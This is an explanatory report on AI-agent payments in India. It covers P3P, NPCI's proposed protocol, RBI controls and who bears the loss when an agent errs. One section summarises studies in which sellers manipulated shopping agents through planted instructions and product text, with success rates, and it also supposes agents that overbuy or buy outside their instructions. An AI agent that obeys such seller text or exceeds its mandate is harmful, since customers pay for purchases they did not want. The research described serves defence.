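1. **The mandate.** Gullak asks Pine Labs to create a mandate, using either Reserve Pay or a one-time mandate. Gullak shows the customer a QR code, and the customer scans it with a UPI app and approves the mandate there.
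2. **The agent's permissions.** Gullak registers its agent with Grantex, a separate platform that handles identity and spending controls. It gives the agent permission to start payments and sets a maximum for each one.
3. **The order.** The price falls below ₹16,000, and the agent asks Gullak's server for ₹500 of gold.
4. **The payment request.** The server answers with HTTP 402, a standard web code that means "Payment Required". The answer includes a machine-readable description of the payment that the server wants.
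5. **The token.** The agent's software reads this description and gets a one-time payment token from Pine Labs.
6. **The check.** The agent repeats its request, this time with the payment token and a Grantex token. The server verifies the Grantex token before it asks for any money.
7. **The debit.** Pine Labs collects the ₹500 under the mandate. The server then supplies the gold and a receipt.

The payment token is valid only for a particular purchase and amount, and it expires, according to Pine Labs' overview of the protocol. A thief who copied it could not use it to buy something else.

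These controls don't check the price of gold, the condition that matters most to the customer. The mandate limits how much money can leave the account, and the two Grantex permissions limit what the agent can spend at once. If the agent misread the price and bought at ₹16,800 a gram, the ₹500 payment would still pass every check. Gullak both sells the gold and runs the agent that decides when to buy it, so customers would need an independent record of the price to check whether the agent had followed their rule.

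Pine Labs says that Grantex gives the customer "absolute control", but in its guide the developer creates the agent and chooses the maximum payment. The agent also presents a stored "grant", presumably a record of the customer's permission, but the guide doesn't show how the customer gives that permission. The customer's most direct control is therefore the mandate in the UPI app.

Pine Labs has not said which kind of mandate Gullak uses. A Reserve Pay block might expire before the price fell far enough, and a one-time mandate would cover only one purchase.

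The electronics chain Vijay Sales, which has more than 150 stores, is testing P3P for customers who want an agent to buy a smartphone or a refrigerator when the price falls to a target. Many of these products cost more than Reserve Pay's ₹10,000 limit, so a one-time mandate would suit them better. In June Pine Labs was discussing card payments with the card networks, but its guide now lists cards as available. The customer enters the card details and a one-time code at the start, and the merchant collects later payments under that authorisation.

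Pine Labs describes P3P as live in production, which takes it further than the pilots. It has not published how many Gullak customers have set a rule, how many purchases the agent has made or how many of those missed the target price. Pine Labs' chief executive, Amrish Rau, called the protocol "completely compliant" with existing guidelines, Kawale reports in *India shouldn't look to West for agentic payment protocols*. The published accounts of the launch don't include the RBI's view.

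### Paytm's read-only link

Paytm launched a ChatGPT plugin for merchants on 7 September 2026. Shop owners can ask ChatGPT about payments, refunds, settlements and sales trends, but the plugin can't start a payment, issue a refund or move money, according to The New Indian Express. If ChatGPT misunderstands a question, the owner may get the wrong sales total, but no money leaves the account. That makes the plugin much safer than P3P, but it doesn't help a customer's agent pay.

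### The case for a common standard

Each of the shopping pilots connected one AI assistant to a short list of merchants through one payment company. At the festival where Razorpay presented its ChatGPT pilot, Cashfree launched a competing product that takes over the chat when the customer is ready to pay (Inc42, *GFF 2025*, 2025). Both companies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside software. MCP makes the technical connection easier, but a bank or UPI app still has to decide which agents to trust.

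Without common rules, each company that makes an agent may need a separate agreement with each UPI app. If 20 companies made shopping agents and customers used 10 UPI apps, connecting every agent to every app would take 200 agreements. If all of them joined one scheme, 30 registrations would be enough, and a new agent would need one registration instead of 10 agreements. Kawale's sources say that avoiding these separate agreements is a main reason for NPCI's protocol.

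A single standard would probably help small companies most. OpenAI can find a bank and a payment company willing to work with it, but a developer in Pune with a good grocery agent may not have the staff to negotiate with 10 apps.

A common standard could also make mistakes easier to investigate. If every company recorded instructions and consent in its own format, a bank would have to work out each format before comparing the customer's, agent's and merchant's records.

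UPI's history offers some support for the case for shared infrastructure. NPCI launched Reserve Pay during the October 2025 festival, and within days Razorpay, Cashfree and Navi announced products that used it. NPCI supplied the common part, and the companies competed on what they built with it. A senior payments executive quoted by Kawale expects something similar with agents, because India already has working rules for mandates and authentication that it could adapt.

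Large payment companies told Business Standard in July that they would work with NPCI's protocol rather than build a rival. The newspaper did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included Pine Labs, which had launched P3P a month earlier. Rau had said then that P3P could become the de facto standard if enough merchants adopted it.

P3P and NPCI's protocol might not have to compete. P3P mainly covers how an agent and a merchant agree on a payment and how the merchant collects it, while NPCI's registry would help banks recognise the agent. Pine Labs could in principle keep its payment requests and replace or supplement Grantex's identity check with NPCI's.

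Supporters of both protocols also appeal to national independence. Rau argued that India should not look to the West for its payment protocols, and one of Business Standard's sources said in September that the country needs its own. This is a reason not to rely on Google's AP2 or Visa's protocol, but it doesn't settle whether the Indian standard should come from NPCI or from a private company.

Even if NPCI succeeds, India will not have a single standard for every payment. NPCI is developing the RuPay Agentic Protocol for its domestic card network, and Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes. A shop that accepts UPI and all three card networks might have to support four standards. NPCI could reduce the work by using its planned registry for both UPI and RuPay.

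India's approach probably differs less from that of the card networks than the news site Forkast suggests, since NPCI's protocol would reportedly leave UPI's underlying rails unchanged. Forkast expects India to build agents into its national payment system "from the ground up", while the card networks add trust signals to existing systems. Forkast's stronger point is that one standard on UPI would cover most of India's digital payments.

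### The costs, and the replies

The most serious drawback is that NPCI would decide which agents could use UPI. Today, a developer rejected by Razorpay can try Cashfree or Pine Labs. If NPCI rejected the developer, or suspended an agent by mistake, the developer might have no other way to make agentic payments on UPI. NPCI also has a commercial interest, because its subsidiary runs the BHIM app, which NPCI wants to offer as a "sovereign" alternative to the larger apps. BHIM has only about 1% of the market, so this conflict of interest is small for now.

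But NPCI already has much of this power, since it controls who joins UPI and which software customers can link through UPI Circle. A registry with published criteria would be more transparent than the current arrangement. Regulating the registry, as one of Kawale's sources proposed, would provide some protection against unfair decisions. Rejected developers would also need to know why they were rejected and be able to appeal, but no report mentions an appeals process.

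A common standard may also change more slowly than a private one. Pine Labs launched P3P in June and has since added cards, while NPCI's protocol has been on hold since September. If companies had to wait for NPCI and the RBI to agree on each new feature, they might leave useful ideas untested.

But the comparison makes Pine Labs look somewhat better than it should. P3P could launch quickly because it uses mandates that the RBI had already allowed, and the concerns that delayed NPCI's protocol, such as agents acting outside their instructions, also apply to Gullak's agent. Private control has not always led to fast growth either, since the ChatGPT pilot had no wider rollout in its first eight months. According to MPAI's *Merchants' Day Conference 2026* (2026), Ishan Sharma of Juspay told a merchants' conference that India's payment systems and regulations had to catch up before they could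 fully support autonomous purchases. If he is right, companies need some of this slow work on systems and regulations whoever owns the protocol.

NPCI could limit the delay if its standard covered only how an agent identifies itself and how a customer's permission reaches the bank, leaving product searches, baskets and checkouts to the companies. One of Kawale's sources said payments and commerce would "remain separate", which suggests NPCI intends something like this.

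Admission rules could favour large firms even if NPCI treated every applicant alike, because a security audit that costs OpenAI a trivial sum could use up a start-up's annual budget. The trials so far have mostly involved large AI companies, banks and well-known shopping apps. But Pine Labs lets any developer open a free account and test P3P, although a merchant must complete its onboarding before taking real payments.

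Without a single standard, however, a small developer could find it even harder, because it would have to satisfy each bank and payment company separately. One demanding audit that every bank accepts may cost less than five easier ones. NPCI could also offer a free test system and a cheaper entry level for agents with low spending limits, say ₹500 a payment. Whether the registry helps small firms will depend more on such details than on the number of standards.

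Finally, Google Pay and PhonePe already dominate UPI, with a combined share of more than 80% according to The Next Web and three-quarters according to Deccan Chronicle. If customers had to link agents through their usual UPI app, these two companies would control a step that most agents need. Google also makes Gemini, so it would have a reason to make linking Gemini easier than linking ChatGPT.

NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, argues that people can easily switch between UPI apps, and that the concentration exists because new apps have no good way to make money. Agents might weaken the two apps' position a little, since Rau expects many payments to start in ChatGPT or Claude instead of a UPI app. But he also expects the apps to remain the "home" of UPI, and a customer who has linked three agents through PhonePe would have a new reason to stay there. A 30% cap on any one app's share of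 UPI payments is due to take effect on 31 December 2026, unless NPCI postpones it again.

A common standard could make this problem easier to control, though it would not remove it. NPCI could require every UPI app to accept any registered agent on the same terms, and test whether they did. If the apps made private deals with AI companies instead, Google Pay and PhonePe could choose their partners. NPCI would also need to set a deadline for the two apps to support the standard. Neither supports Reserve Pay yet, according to Pine Labs, and a protocol without them would be out of reach for most UPI customers.

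## How an agent's purchase can go wrong and what the user can stop

A common standard would let more agents pay through UPI, but the agents could still make purchases their users don't want. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, imagines an agent that orders a cheaper product than the customer normally buys, interprets "usual groceries" differently from the customer, or lets an online platform steer it towards something more expensive. Sakhuja adds the case of an agent that buys something after its user thinks its permission has ended.

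In all these cases, the bank debits the amount requested and the shop receives it, so the payment itself succeeds. Dubey points out that the RBI's 2019 rules on failed transactions, which entitle customers to a timely reversal and compensation, also apply when a linked device or piece of software causes the failure. But those rules don't cover an unwanted grocery order if the payment went through.

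### Six failures and four safeguards

Suppose a customer gives a grocery agent a weekly budget of ₹3,000. Four safeguards might help: a spending cap enforced by the bank, a check against NPCI's planned registry, an instruction the customer signs in advance (as in AP2), and a log of completed payments.

| Failure | Spending cap | Registry check | Signed instruction | Transaction log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
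| Wrong item | Limits the loss | No effect | Prevents it if the instruction names the item and someone checks the basket | Records it only if the log includes the basket |
| Duplicate order | Prevents it if the second order exceeds the cap | No effect | Prevents it if the instruction works only once | Records it |
| Two instructions read separately | Prevents it if one cap covers both | No effect | Records what the user asked for | Records the total |
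| Payment after permission ended | Limits the loss | No effect | Prevents it if the bank checks that the instruction is still in force | Records the time |
| Manipulation by a seller's text | Limits the loss | No effect | Prevents purchases outside its terms | Records the purchase but not the reason |
| Stolen credential | Limits the loss | Prevents further payments once NPCI suspends the agent | Limits the thief to its terms | Records payments in the agent's name |

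A duplicate order can happen when a shop's confirmation arrives late and the agent tries again. A ₹3,000 cap on total spending would block the second of two ₹1,850 orders, but would let two ₹1,200 orders through. Online shops often prevent duplicates by giving each order a unique number and refusing to charge twice for the same number. That works if the agent repeats its original request, but not if it fills a new basket.

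Conflicting instructions are harder to handle. On Sunday the customer tells the agent to spend at most ₹3,000 a week on groceries, and on Tuesday to buy food for a party for up to ₹2,000. An agent that treats these as separate budgets could spend ₹5,000. Signatures don't prevent this, because each purchase fits a valid instruction. A weekly cap would stop the agent at ₹3,000, but that would be wrong if the customer meant the party food as an extra, so the agent would have to ask the customer.

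The timing of a withdrawal also matters. UPI Circle checks at every payment that the delegation is active, so an order placed after the user withdraws permission should fail. With Reserve Pay, however, the agent might order groceries on Monday night and the customer might cancel the block on Tuesday morning, after the grocer has packed the order but before taking the money. A log of both times would show which came first, but someone would still have to decide whether the grocer can charge the customer.

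The registry protects users least against manipulation, because a manipulated agent is still genuine and approved by NPCI. Several experiments have tested how easily a seller can mislead an agent.

### Agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. The researchers ran separate experiments with Mexican restaurants and with contractors, and repeated each experiment five times. A customer's agent had to find one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid.

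The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items, so a dinner that costs $20 on average is worth $40. An agent that buys it for $18 at a restaurant with all the requested amenities scores 22. An agent that pays $15 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating scores −15, because the fit is 0.

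When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a more realistic search tool, the commercial models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

Longer search results made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

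The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that answer first, though by their own figures it was only about 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% against 13.3%). A related test, of whether agents preferred businesses at the top of the search results, used three identical businesses. If this one did too, taking the first offer cost the customer nothing in the experiment, but it could be expensive in a market where prices differ.

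The researchers then let some businesses cheat by using false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions planted for the customer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, though the strongest planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the cheating business when given planted instructions.

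Another open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without any clear criteria and sometimes stopped before paying. A spending cap would limit the overbuying. The researchers examined only seven of its runs by hand, so they can't say how common these problems were. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Tests of AP2

AP2's signatures may not protect users against such sellers. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), by Debi and colleagues, argues that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the system executes but doesn't constrain how the agent decides.

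Debi and colleagues had little data: ten trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all on buying basketball shoes, and no comparison with honest sellers. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study. In their scenario, the user and the shopping agent are honest, but a dishonest merchant has joined the marketplace and controls the text of its own product listings. They tried to cause three kinds of failure, using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

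| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fetch another user's payment details | 90% |
| Build a cart that differed from what the user had seen | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product over a cheaper one | 73.3% |

The carts passed all of AP2's checks, because every signature was valid and nobody had altered the carts after signing.

The third failure is the most worrying for ordinary shoppers. The text that caused it contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore a seller's commands is not enough to prevent it. The text worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, and on Google's consumer assistant. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, which suggests that developers can train models to resist it. But resistance did not depend on the vendor, the price or the model's general ability,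 so paying for a better model would not necessarily make a customer safer.

These rates come from AP2's sample agent for users who are present, which sets no conditions on the purchase. The sample for absent users restricts the payees and the amount. Such conditions might have prevented some of the bad purchases, but an agent with a weekly limit of ₹3,000 could still pick the more expensive of two cooking oils.

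Louck and colleagues also built a defence that prevents the agent from naming another user's account, compares the cart with the listing the user saw, and flags spending the user did not authorise. It blocked the first two kinds of failure without stopping any honest purchases. It can't block the third, because the cart matches the listing, so it asks the user to confirm the purchase. They found that a stated budget removes the burden of these extra questions, presumably because the system can then check prices against it. A budget for each item would work better than one for the whole week.

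### How far the results carry over to UPI

None of these experiments used UPI. The 90% result is the least relevant, because it depends on how AP2's sample agent looks up payment methods. An agent linked through UPI Circle asks its PSP bank to make a payment, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests it can look up other people's accounts.

The manipulated choices are much more relevant. They happen while the agent reads a seller's page, before it uses any payment system. UPI would also catch fewer of them than a well-configured version of AP2, because neither NPCI nor the banks see the basket.

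The risk depends partly on where the agent may spend. With UPI Circle, any seller in India whose page the agent reads could try to influence it. Reserve Pay limits the agent to one merchant, but if that merchant is a large marketplace, thousands of sellers may still be competing for the order. Agents' preference for the first offer may matter less initially, because agents in the Indian pilots search a shop's catalogue instead of waiting for rival businesses to send offers.

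In the published examples from the ChatGPT and Claude pilots, the user confirms the choice before the agent pays, and so has a chance to notice a strange product or price. Reuters' sources expect NPCI's protocol to allow payments without individual approval. Such payments would remove that chance, and the user would have to rely more on limits set in advance.

### Sakhuja's mandate for an agent

Sakhuja's October 2026 article proposes what those limits should be. She wants India to create a new kind of financial consent for agents instead of applying the rules for automatic debits. Her proposed mandate has five terms, plus a record of each purchase that she calls "memory". The table applies them to a grocery budget of ₹3,000 a week, a figure from her example. The other details are illustrative.

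| Term | In the grocery mandate | What UPI's present tools can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Groceries and household items, but not electronics from the same platform | Nothing |
| Value | ₹3,000 a week and ₹2,000 per order | UPI Circle: a monthly total and ₹5,000 per payment. Reserve Pay: ₹3,000 for seven days at one merchant. Recurring mandate: a weekly maximum at one merchant |
| Time | Ends after three months unless the user renews it | Reserve Pay ends within 90 days and a recurring mandate on a set date. UPI Circle continues until the user ends it or six months pass without use |
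| Merchant or category | Three chosen grocers | Reserve Pay and recurring mandates: one merchant each. UPI Circle: any merchant in India |
| Revocation | One action stops the agent everywhere, immediately | The user can end each permission, but separately |
| Memory | What the user asked for, how the agent understood it and why it paid | Only the payment details, such as amount, payee and time |

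Suppose the agent spends ₹1,850 at one of the grocers on Monday and tries to spend ₹1,400 at another on Thursday. Sakhuja's mandate would block the second payment because the total would be ₹3,250. UPI Circle would allow the second payment if it was within the monthly limit.

A weekly budget or a list of grocers would be a fairly small addition to UPI, but the purpose of a payment is harder to enforce, because one platform may sell both groceries and electronics. The platform would have to check the basket or send the bank a separate payment for each type of goods.

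Universal revocation would also need new arrangements. A customer whose agent uses UPI Circle, two Reserve Pay blocks and a recurring mandate has to end four permissions separately, and could easily miss one in an emergency.

Sakhuja's most original term is the record. An entry might show that the customer asked for the usual groceries, that the agent took this to mean last month's list, and that it switched brands because the usual one had gone up in price. If a seller had misled the agent, the entry could point an investigator to the misleading text on the seller's page.

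An AI model's explanation of a choice doesn't always give the real cause, so the record should also include the material the agent used, such as the listings it read. The agent's maker is best placed to keep the record but may be a party to the dispute. Giving the customer a signed copy at the time of purchase would make later changes easier to detect. It would also keep details of the household's shopping out of NPCI's logs. Sakhuja wants the same minimum record for every approved agent, bank and payment app, which would make the copies comparable.

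### The RBI's draft of 23 November

The RBI has proposed controls that resemble parts of Sakhuja's mandate, although it designed them to prevent fraud, not to supervise agents. It published seven draft directions for different categories of bank on 23 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *RBI Proposes New Stop Switch Facility to Prevent Digital Bank Fraud*. Comments close on 14 December. MK's *RBI draft* reports that the customer controls would take effect on 1 July 2027.

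Panda (2026), in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*, gives the fullest account. Banks would have to let customers:

- turn a digital payment channel off and on again
- set a maximum per transaction, per beneficiary and per day on a channel
- set a daily maximum across all digital channels
- choose hours when a channel stays off
- use a "stop switch" to block future outward debits from the account

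Mint's *RBI proposes digital payment safeguards* (2026) reports that customers could turn off channels, including UPI. They could also lower a channel's existing limits but not raise them.

These limits would not fit a weekly budget well. Dividing a weekly budget of ₹3,000 by seven gives a daily limit of about ₹429, which would block an ordinary weekly shop. A daily limit of ₹2,000 would allow an order of ₹1,850 but also up to ₹14,000 of spending in a week. Banks may offer further controls, and a weekly limit would be an obvious addition.

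The limits would also apply to the whole channel, so a customer who lowered the UPI limit to restrain an agent would restrict their own UPI payments too. None of the reported controls sets a limit just for payments by software. Setting hours when a channel stays off may be more useful, since a customer could turn UPI off overnight with little inconvenience.

Another proposal would require a trusted person to approve large transfers. Panda reports that it excludes UPI payments and all payments to merchants, so it would not apply to a shopping agent's purchases.

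### What would happen after pressing the stop switch

The stop switch would block customer-initiated debits, new payment mandates and standing instructions, and registration of the account on new third-party UPI apps. The account could still receive money. Existing recurring mandates, loan repayments and bank charges would continue, and the switch would not affect liens, which are holds on money in an account.

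It is unclear how the draft treats delegated payments and reserved money, since neither Panda nor Mint's *RBI proposes greater customer control for fraud prevention* (2026) mentions UPI Circle or Reserve Pay.

Suppose a customer wakes at 2 a.m., finds that an agent has placed the same grocery order three times, and presses the switch. If the agent pays through UPI Circle, whether the switch stops further payments depends on whether the draft treats them as "customer-initiated". They might count because the customer's own PSP bank sends the payment request, but the agent starts them while the customer is asleep. Banks also store the delegation as a mandate, so a bank might treat it like the existing recurring mandates, which the switch does not stop, even though the agent's purchases follow no fixed schedule. In that case, the agent could keep making payments until it reached its limit or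 the customer removed the link.

With Reserve Pay, the bank has already blocked the money and the shop requests the debit. This looks more like a lien than a new payment by the customer, so the shop might still collect for the three orders and any later ones. The switch would probably prevent the customer from creating new blocks, because each requires a new mandate, so the loss could not exceed what remained in the existing blocks.

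A recurring mandate would stay in force. The customer would have to withdraw it separately, or opt out of the next payment after receiving the 24-hour notice. This exclusion makes sense for insurance premiums and electricity bills, which customers still want to pay when they are worried about fraud, but less sense for a mandate that lets an agent decide what to buy each week.

The switch would have even less effect on a wallet such as Cashfree's, because the money has already left the bank account. A bank could stop the customer from topping up the wallet but presumably could not stop the agent from spending the money already in it.

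The customer would therefore need to press the switch, remove the agent's link, and cancel any mandates and blocks of reserved money. The RBI could simplify this by stating in the final directions that the switch suspends all delegations to software. Cancelling every block automatically would be unfair, because a grocer may already have delivered the goods. A fairer rule would let merchants collect only for orders placed before the customer pressed the switch. Banks would then need a reliable record of when the agent placed each order, and the published descriptions of Reserve Pay do not mention one.

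## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

India has no clear rule on who bears the loss when an agent uses valid credentials to buy something its user didn't want, for example when a grocer collects payment for an order the customer tried to stop. It does have detailed rules for payments made by fraudsters and payments that fail partway through.

### The liability rules before and after 1 January 2027

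The RBI's *Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct Directions* (2025) contain the current rules on unauthorised payments and consolidate instructions dating back to a 2017 circular. Under that circular, a customer loses nothing if the fault lies elsewhere in the payment system and they report the payment within three working days. A customer who takes four to seven working days bears the loss up to a cap, ₹10,000 for an ordinary savings account. The cap doesn't help with small purchases, so someone who reports a ₹1,850 payment on the fifth working day could lose all of it. Negligent customers bore most of their losses, according to Mint's *Lost money to cyber fraud?*.

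The RBI (2026) announced new rules for seven kinds of bank on 24 June. The rules apply to payments from 1 January 2027. NPCI's protocol is still on hold, so disputes over payments made through it will almost certainly fall under the new rules. The table is based on the RBI's *Third Amendment Directions* for local area banks (2026). *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), by the law firm Economic Laws Practice, describes the same scheme for commercial banks.

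| Cause of the fraudulent payment | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| The bank's negligence, including a system malfunction | The bank, even if the customer never reports the payment |
| A failure elsewhere in the system, for example at a UPI app (a "third-party breach") | Not the customer, if they report it within five calendar days; after that, the bank's own policy decides |
| The customer's negligence, for example sharing a PIN | The customer, until they report it, less any compensation |
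| Any cause, if the payment is unauthorised and happens after the customer has reported the fraud | The bank |

A payment counts as fraudulent if a third party makes it with credentials obtained from the customer by fraud, if the customer approves it under coercion, or if it is unauthorised. An unauthorised payment is one "not authorised by a customer", including payments that result from a bank's negligence or a third-party breach. This definition leaves it largely unclear whether a payment is unauthorised when the customer has authorised an agent but not its latest purchase.

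The bank must prove that the customer is liable, as the 2025 directions already required, and must decide a domestic complaint within 45 days. Negligent customers who lose up to ₹50,000 can recover 85% of the net loss, up to ₹25,000, once in their lives. To qualify, they must report the fraud to both the bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline within five days. The compensation scheme covers only the first year of the new rules.

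The rules do not cover disputes with a merchant over missing or defective goods, according to Mint's *Banks to cover up to 85% of loss, once in lifetime* (2026). Under the RBI's 2019 rules on failed transactions, if a UPI payment leaves the customer's account but the shop never gets confirmation, the money must return automatically within five days. After that, the customer is due ₹100 for each day of delay.

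### Software under the Indian Contract Act

The Indian Contract Act of 1872 defines an agent as "a person employed to do any act for another". Software is not a person, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) likewise found no legally recognised way to delegate payment authority to an AI agent that lacks legal personality. Rising Kashmir cites an article on the legal news site LiveLaw that traces responsibility to the person or company that deployed the AI.

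It is not obvious who "deployed" a shopping assistant. If the customer did, the assistant is a tool and its orders, even mistaken ones, are the customer's own. But the company behind the assistant might be the customer's legal agent. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) raises this possibility for US companies, with the example of a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.

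The difference matters because the Contract Act protects people whose agents disobey them. An agent who departs from instructions must compensate the principal (the person the agent acts for) for any resulting loss. If the agent buys more than the principal authorised, and the extra part cannot be separated from the rest, the principal can reject the whole purchase. The Act's example is an agent who is told to buy 500 sheep but buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price.

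Sellers have some protection too. A principal is bound by an unauthorised purchase if their words or conduct led the seller to believe that the agent had authority. A grocer could argue that a customer created that belief by linking the agent to a bank account.

### Three ways to lose ₹1,850

Ben Charoenwong of the business school INSEAD studied who bears the loss when an agent errs in the first edition of *The Agentic Fine Print*, a research series by Pine Labs. According to The Paypers, he compared the payment rules of India and five Southeast Asian markets as of 8 September 2026 for stolen credentials, purchases beyond the customer's instructions, and errors in carrying out a payment.

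Most of the six markets have rules for unauthorised payments that result from fraud, but none clearly covers an agent that uses valid credentials to buy something outside its mandate. Charoenwong sees this as a gap where contract law, agency rules and payment rules meet, rather than a technological problem. India is the only one of the six where a payment system explicitly names "AI Profiles", presumably in the rules for UPI Circle, but he found that those rules leave key questions open.

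Pine Labs sells agentic payment services, including P3P, so it would benefit if clear rules made merchants more willing to accept agents' orders. But the gap is also visible in the RBI's text.

Suppose a customer links a shopping agent through UPI Circle and tells it to buy only the week's food. The bank then texts the customer about a ₹1,850 payment to an online grocer. The message would look the same if a thief had used the agent's credentials, if the payment had gone wrong, or if the agent had added a kettle to the order. The table lists the arguments each party would probably make.

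| | Stolen credentials | Payment error | Unwanted kettle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | I didn't place this order | I paid, but the grocer says it has no money | I told the agent to buy only food |
| UPI app | The request came from a linked profile | We sent the request once | The request was within the limits |
| Issuer bank | The mandate was active, and the customer was careless | Our debit was correct, and the fault lies elsewhere | The customer authorised the agent |
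| Grocer | We delivered in good faith | We never received the money | We delivered what the agent ordered |
| AI company | The leak was on the customer's side | The agent placed one correct order | The instruction was unclear, and our terms limit our liability |
| Most useful evidence | Login records and the delivery address | Messages between NPCI and the banks | The instruction and the basket |

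### If a thief used the agent's credentials

A customer who reports the theft quickly is well protected against loss. The payment is fraudulent if the thief tricked the customer into revealing the credentials, and unauthorised if the thief took them from someone else.

The five days for reporting a third-party breach start on the day of the payment, even if the customer notices it later. People who use an agent so that they don't have to think about groceries could therefore miss the deadline. Banks must send an instant text message for every payment above ₹500, with a number the customer can reply to with an objection. Text messages are optional for smaller payments, so a thief who made four payments of ₹460 might attract less attention, although customers who have given an email address would still be emailed.

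The bank's best argument is that the customer was negligent. The RBI's examples of negligence include giving credentials to "another person" and downloading malicious apps. An AI agent is not a person, but the list is not exhaustive, and telling an agent the PIN would probably count as negligence. Linking an agent through UPI Circle should not count, because the customer doesn't reveal the PIN to the agent and NPCI has approved the software. NPCI's planned registry could help customers show that they took reasonable care in choosing an agent.

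If the bank does prove negligence, the customer can claim ₹1,572.50 of the ₹1,850 and loses ₹277.50. The RBI pays ₹1,202.50 of the compensation, and the customer's bank and the grocer's bank pay ₹185 each. The customer could not use the scheme again, even after a much larger loss.

Valid authentication does not prove that the customer was negligent. Economic Laws Practice describes a 2026 judgment in which the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about ₹3.8 million to a customer whose phone number fraudsters had taken over. The court held that proof that a one-time code was used was not enough to refuse a refund. By the same reasoning, a bank probably could not refuse to refund an agent's payment merely because the payment carried the signature from a valid mandate.

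The thief might also have stolen the credentials from the AI company. The RBI's examples of a third-party breach are failures at UPI apps, payment aggregators, payment gateways and telecom companies, but its definition covers a deficiency "elsewhere in the system", which could well include one at an AI company. If so, the bank would have to refund a customer who reported in time. It might try to recover the money from the AI company, although the two may have no contract.

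### If the payment itself went wrong

If the bank debited ₹1,850 and the grocer never got confirmation, the 2019 rules apply. The messages between NPCI and the banks should show where the payment failed, even though NPCI can't see the basket.

Who bears the loss from a double payment depends on what caused it. If the bank's system malfunctioned and debited ₹1,850 twice, the bank bears the loss even if the customer never reports it. If the UPI app sent the request twice, this is probably a third-party breach, and the customer needs to report it within five days. But if the agent placed the order twice because the grocer's confirmation was late, both payments succeeded and neither rule clearly applies. The customer has lost ₹1,850 in each case and probably can't tell from the bank statement which of these happened.

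### If the agent bought a kettle

Now suppose the order consists of ₹1,100 of food and a ₹750 electric kettle, from a platform that sells both. The agent used its own credentials, the mandate was active and the payment was well below UPI Circle's ₹5,000 limit, so the payment system has no basis for rejecting it.

Whether the payment was unauthorised depends on what the customer authorised. The bank would say the customer authorised the agent to spend up to the limit, while the customer would say they authorised only food. The RBI's definition doesn't settle this.

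The RBI's March 2026 draft directions for regional rural banks classified a payment as authorised if a "previously authorised third-party" registered with the bank approved it through a mandate. If an AI agent counted as such a third party, the bank would have had a strong case for not bearing the loss. The final text omits the definition, so the customer can argue that the payment was unauthorised, but the omission doesn't mean that the RBI has decided in the customer's favour.

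The March draft also covered customers tricked into sending money to a scammer posing as a legitimate recipient. The final definition also omits this, although Mint's report on the final rules still lists it. Even the draft would have done little for a customer whose agent was misled by a seller's text, because a seller can mislead an agent without posing as someone else.

The UK faces the same question. Under UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), but this leaves open whether consent to an agent covers everything the agent buys. According to Sakhuja, the UK is considering how to treat payments that software makes outside its mandate.

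In India, the bank might avoid the question by classifying the complaint as a dispute with the merchant, even though the grocer delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The bank decides how to classify the complaint, and it has the burden of proof only in complaints about fraudulent payments. Frontier India's *When Your AI Spends Your Rupees, Who Is Responsible?* predicts that each company will point to its own correct records and leave the consumer with "a perfectly documented failure".

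### Proving what the customer asked for

NPCI's log would not list the items bought, so an investigator would need the grocer's record of the kettle purchase and the AI company's record of the instruction to buy only food. Sakhuja similarly argues that a log showing only a payment of ₹1,850 could not resolve a dispute over the choice of merchant.

Matching the records may also be difficult. Fortune (2026) explains that a retailer may recognise the company behind an agent but not the particular agent, while the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Even after matching the records, investigators need evidence of what the customer authorised.

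Card networks have this problem too. In an interview for *Agentic commerce* (Ifrim, 2025), the payments expert Andrew Dresner discussed agents that exceed a budget. Networks such as Visa see the total and a few other details but not the individual items, so they may find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its instructions.

The burden of proof is hard to assign fairly. If the bank had to refund every customer whose claim it couldn't disprove, a dishonest customer could keep the purchase and blame the agent. But customers who had to prove what they told the agent to do might need a record from the AI company, which could lose money by producing it. One solution would be to hold the company liable if it couldn't produce a signed copy of the instruction.

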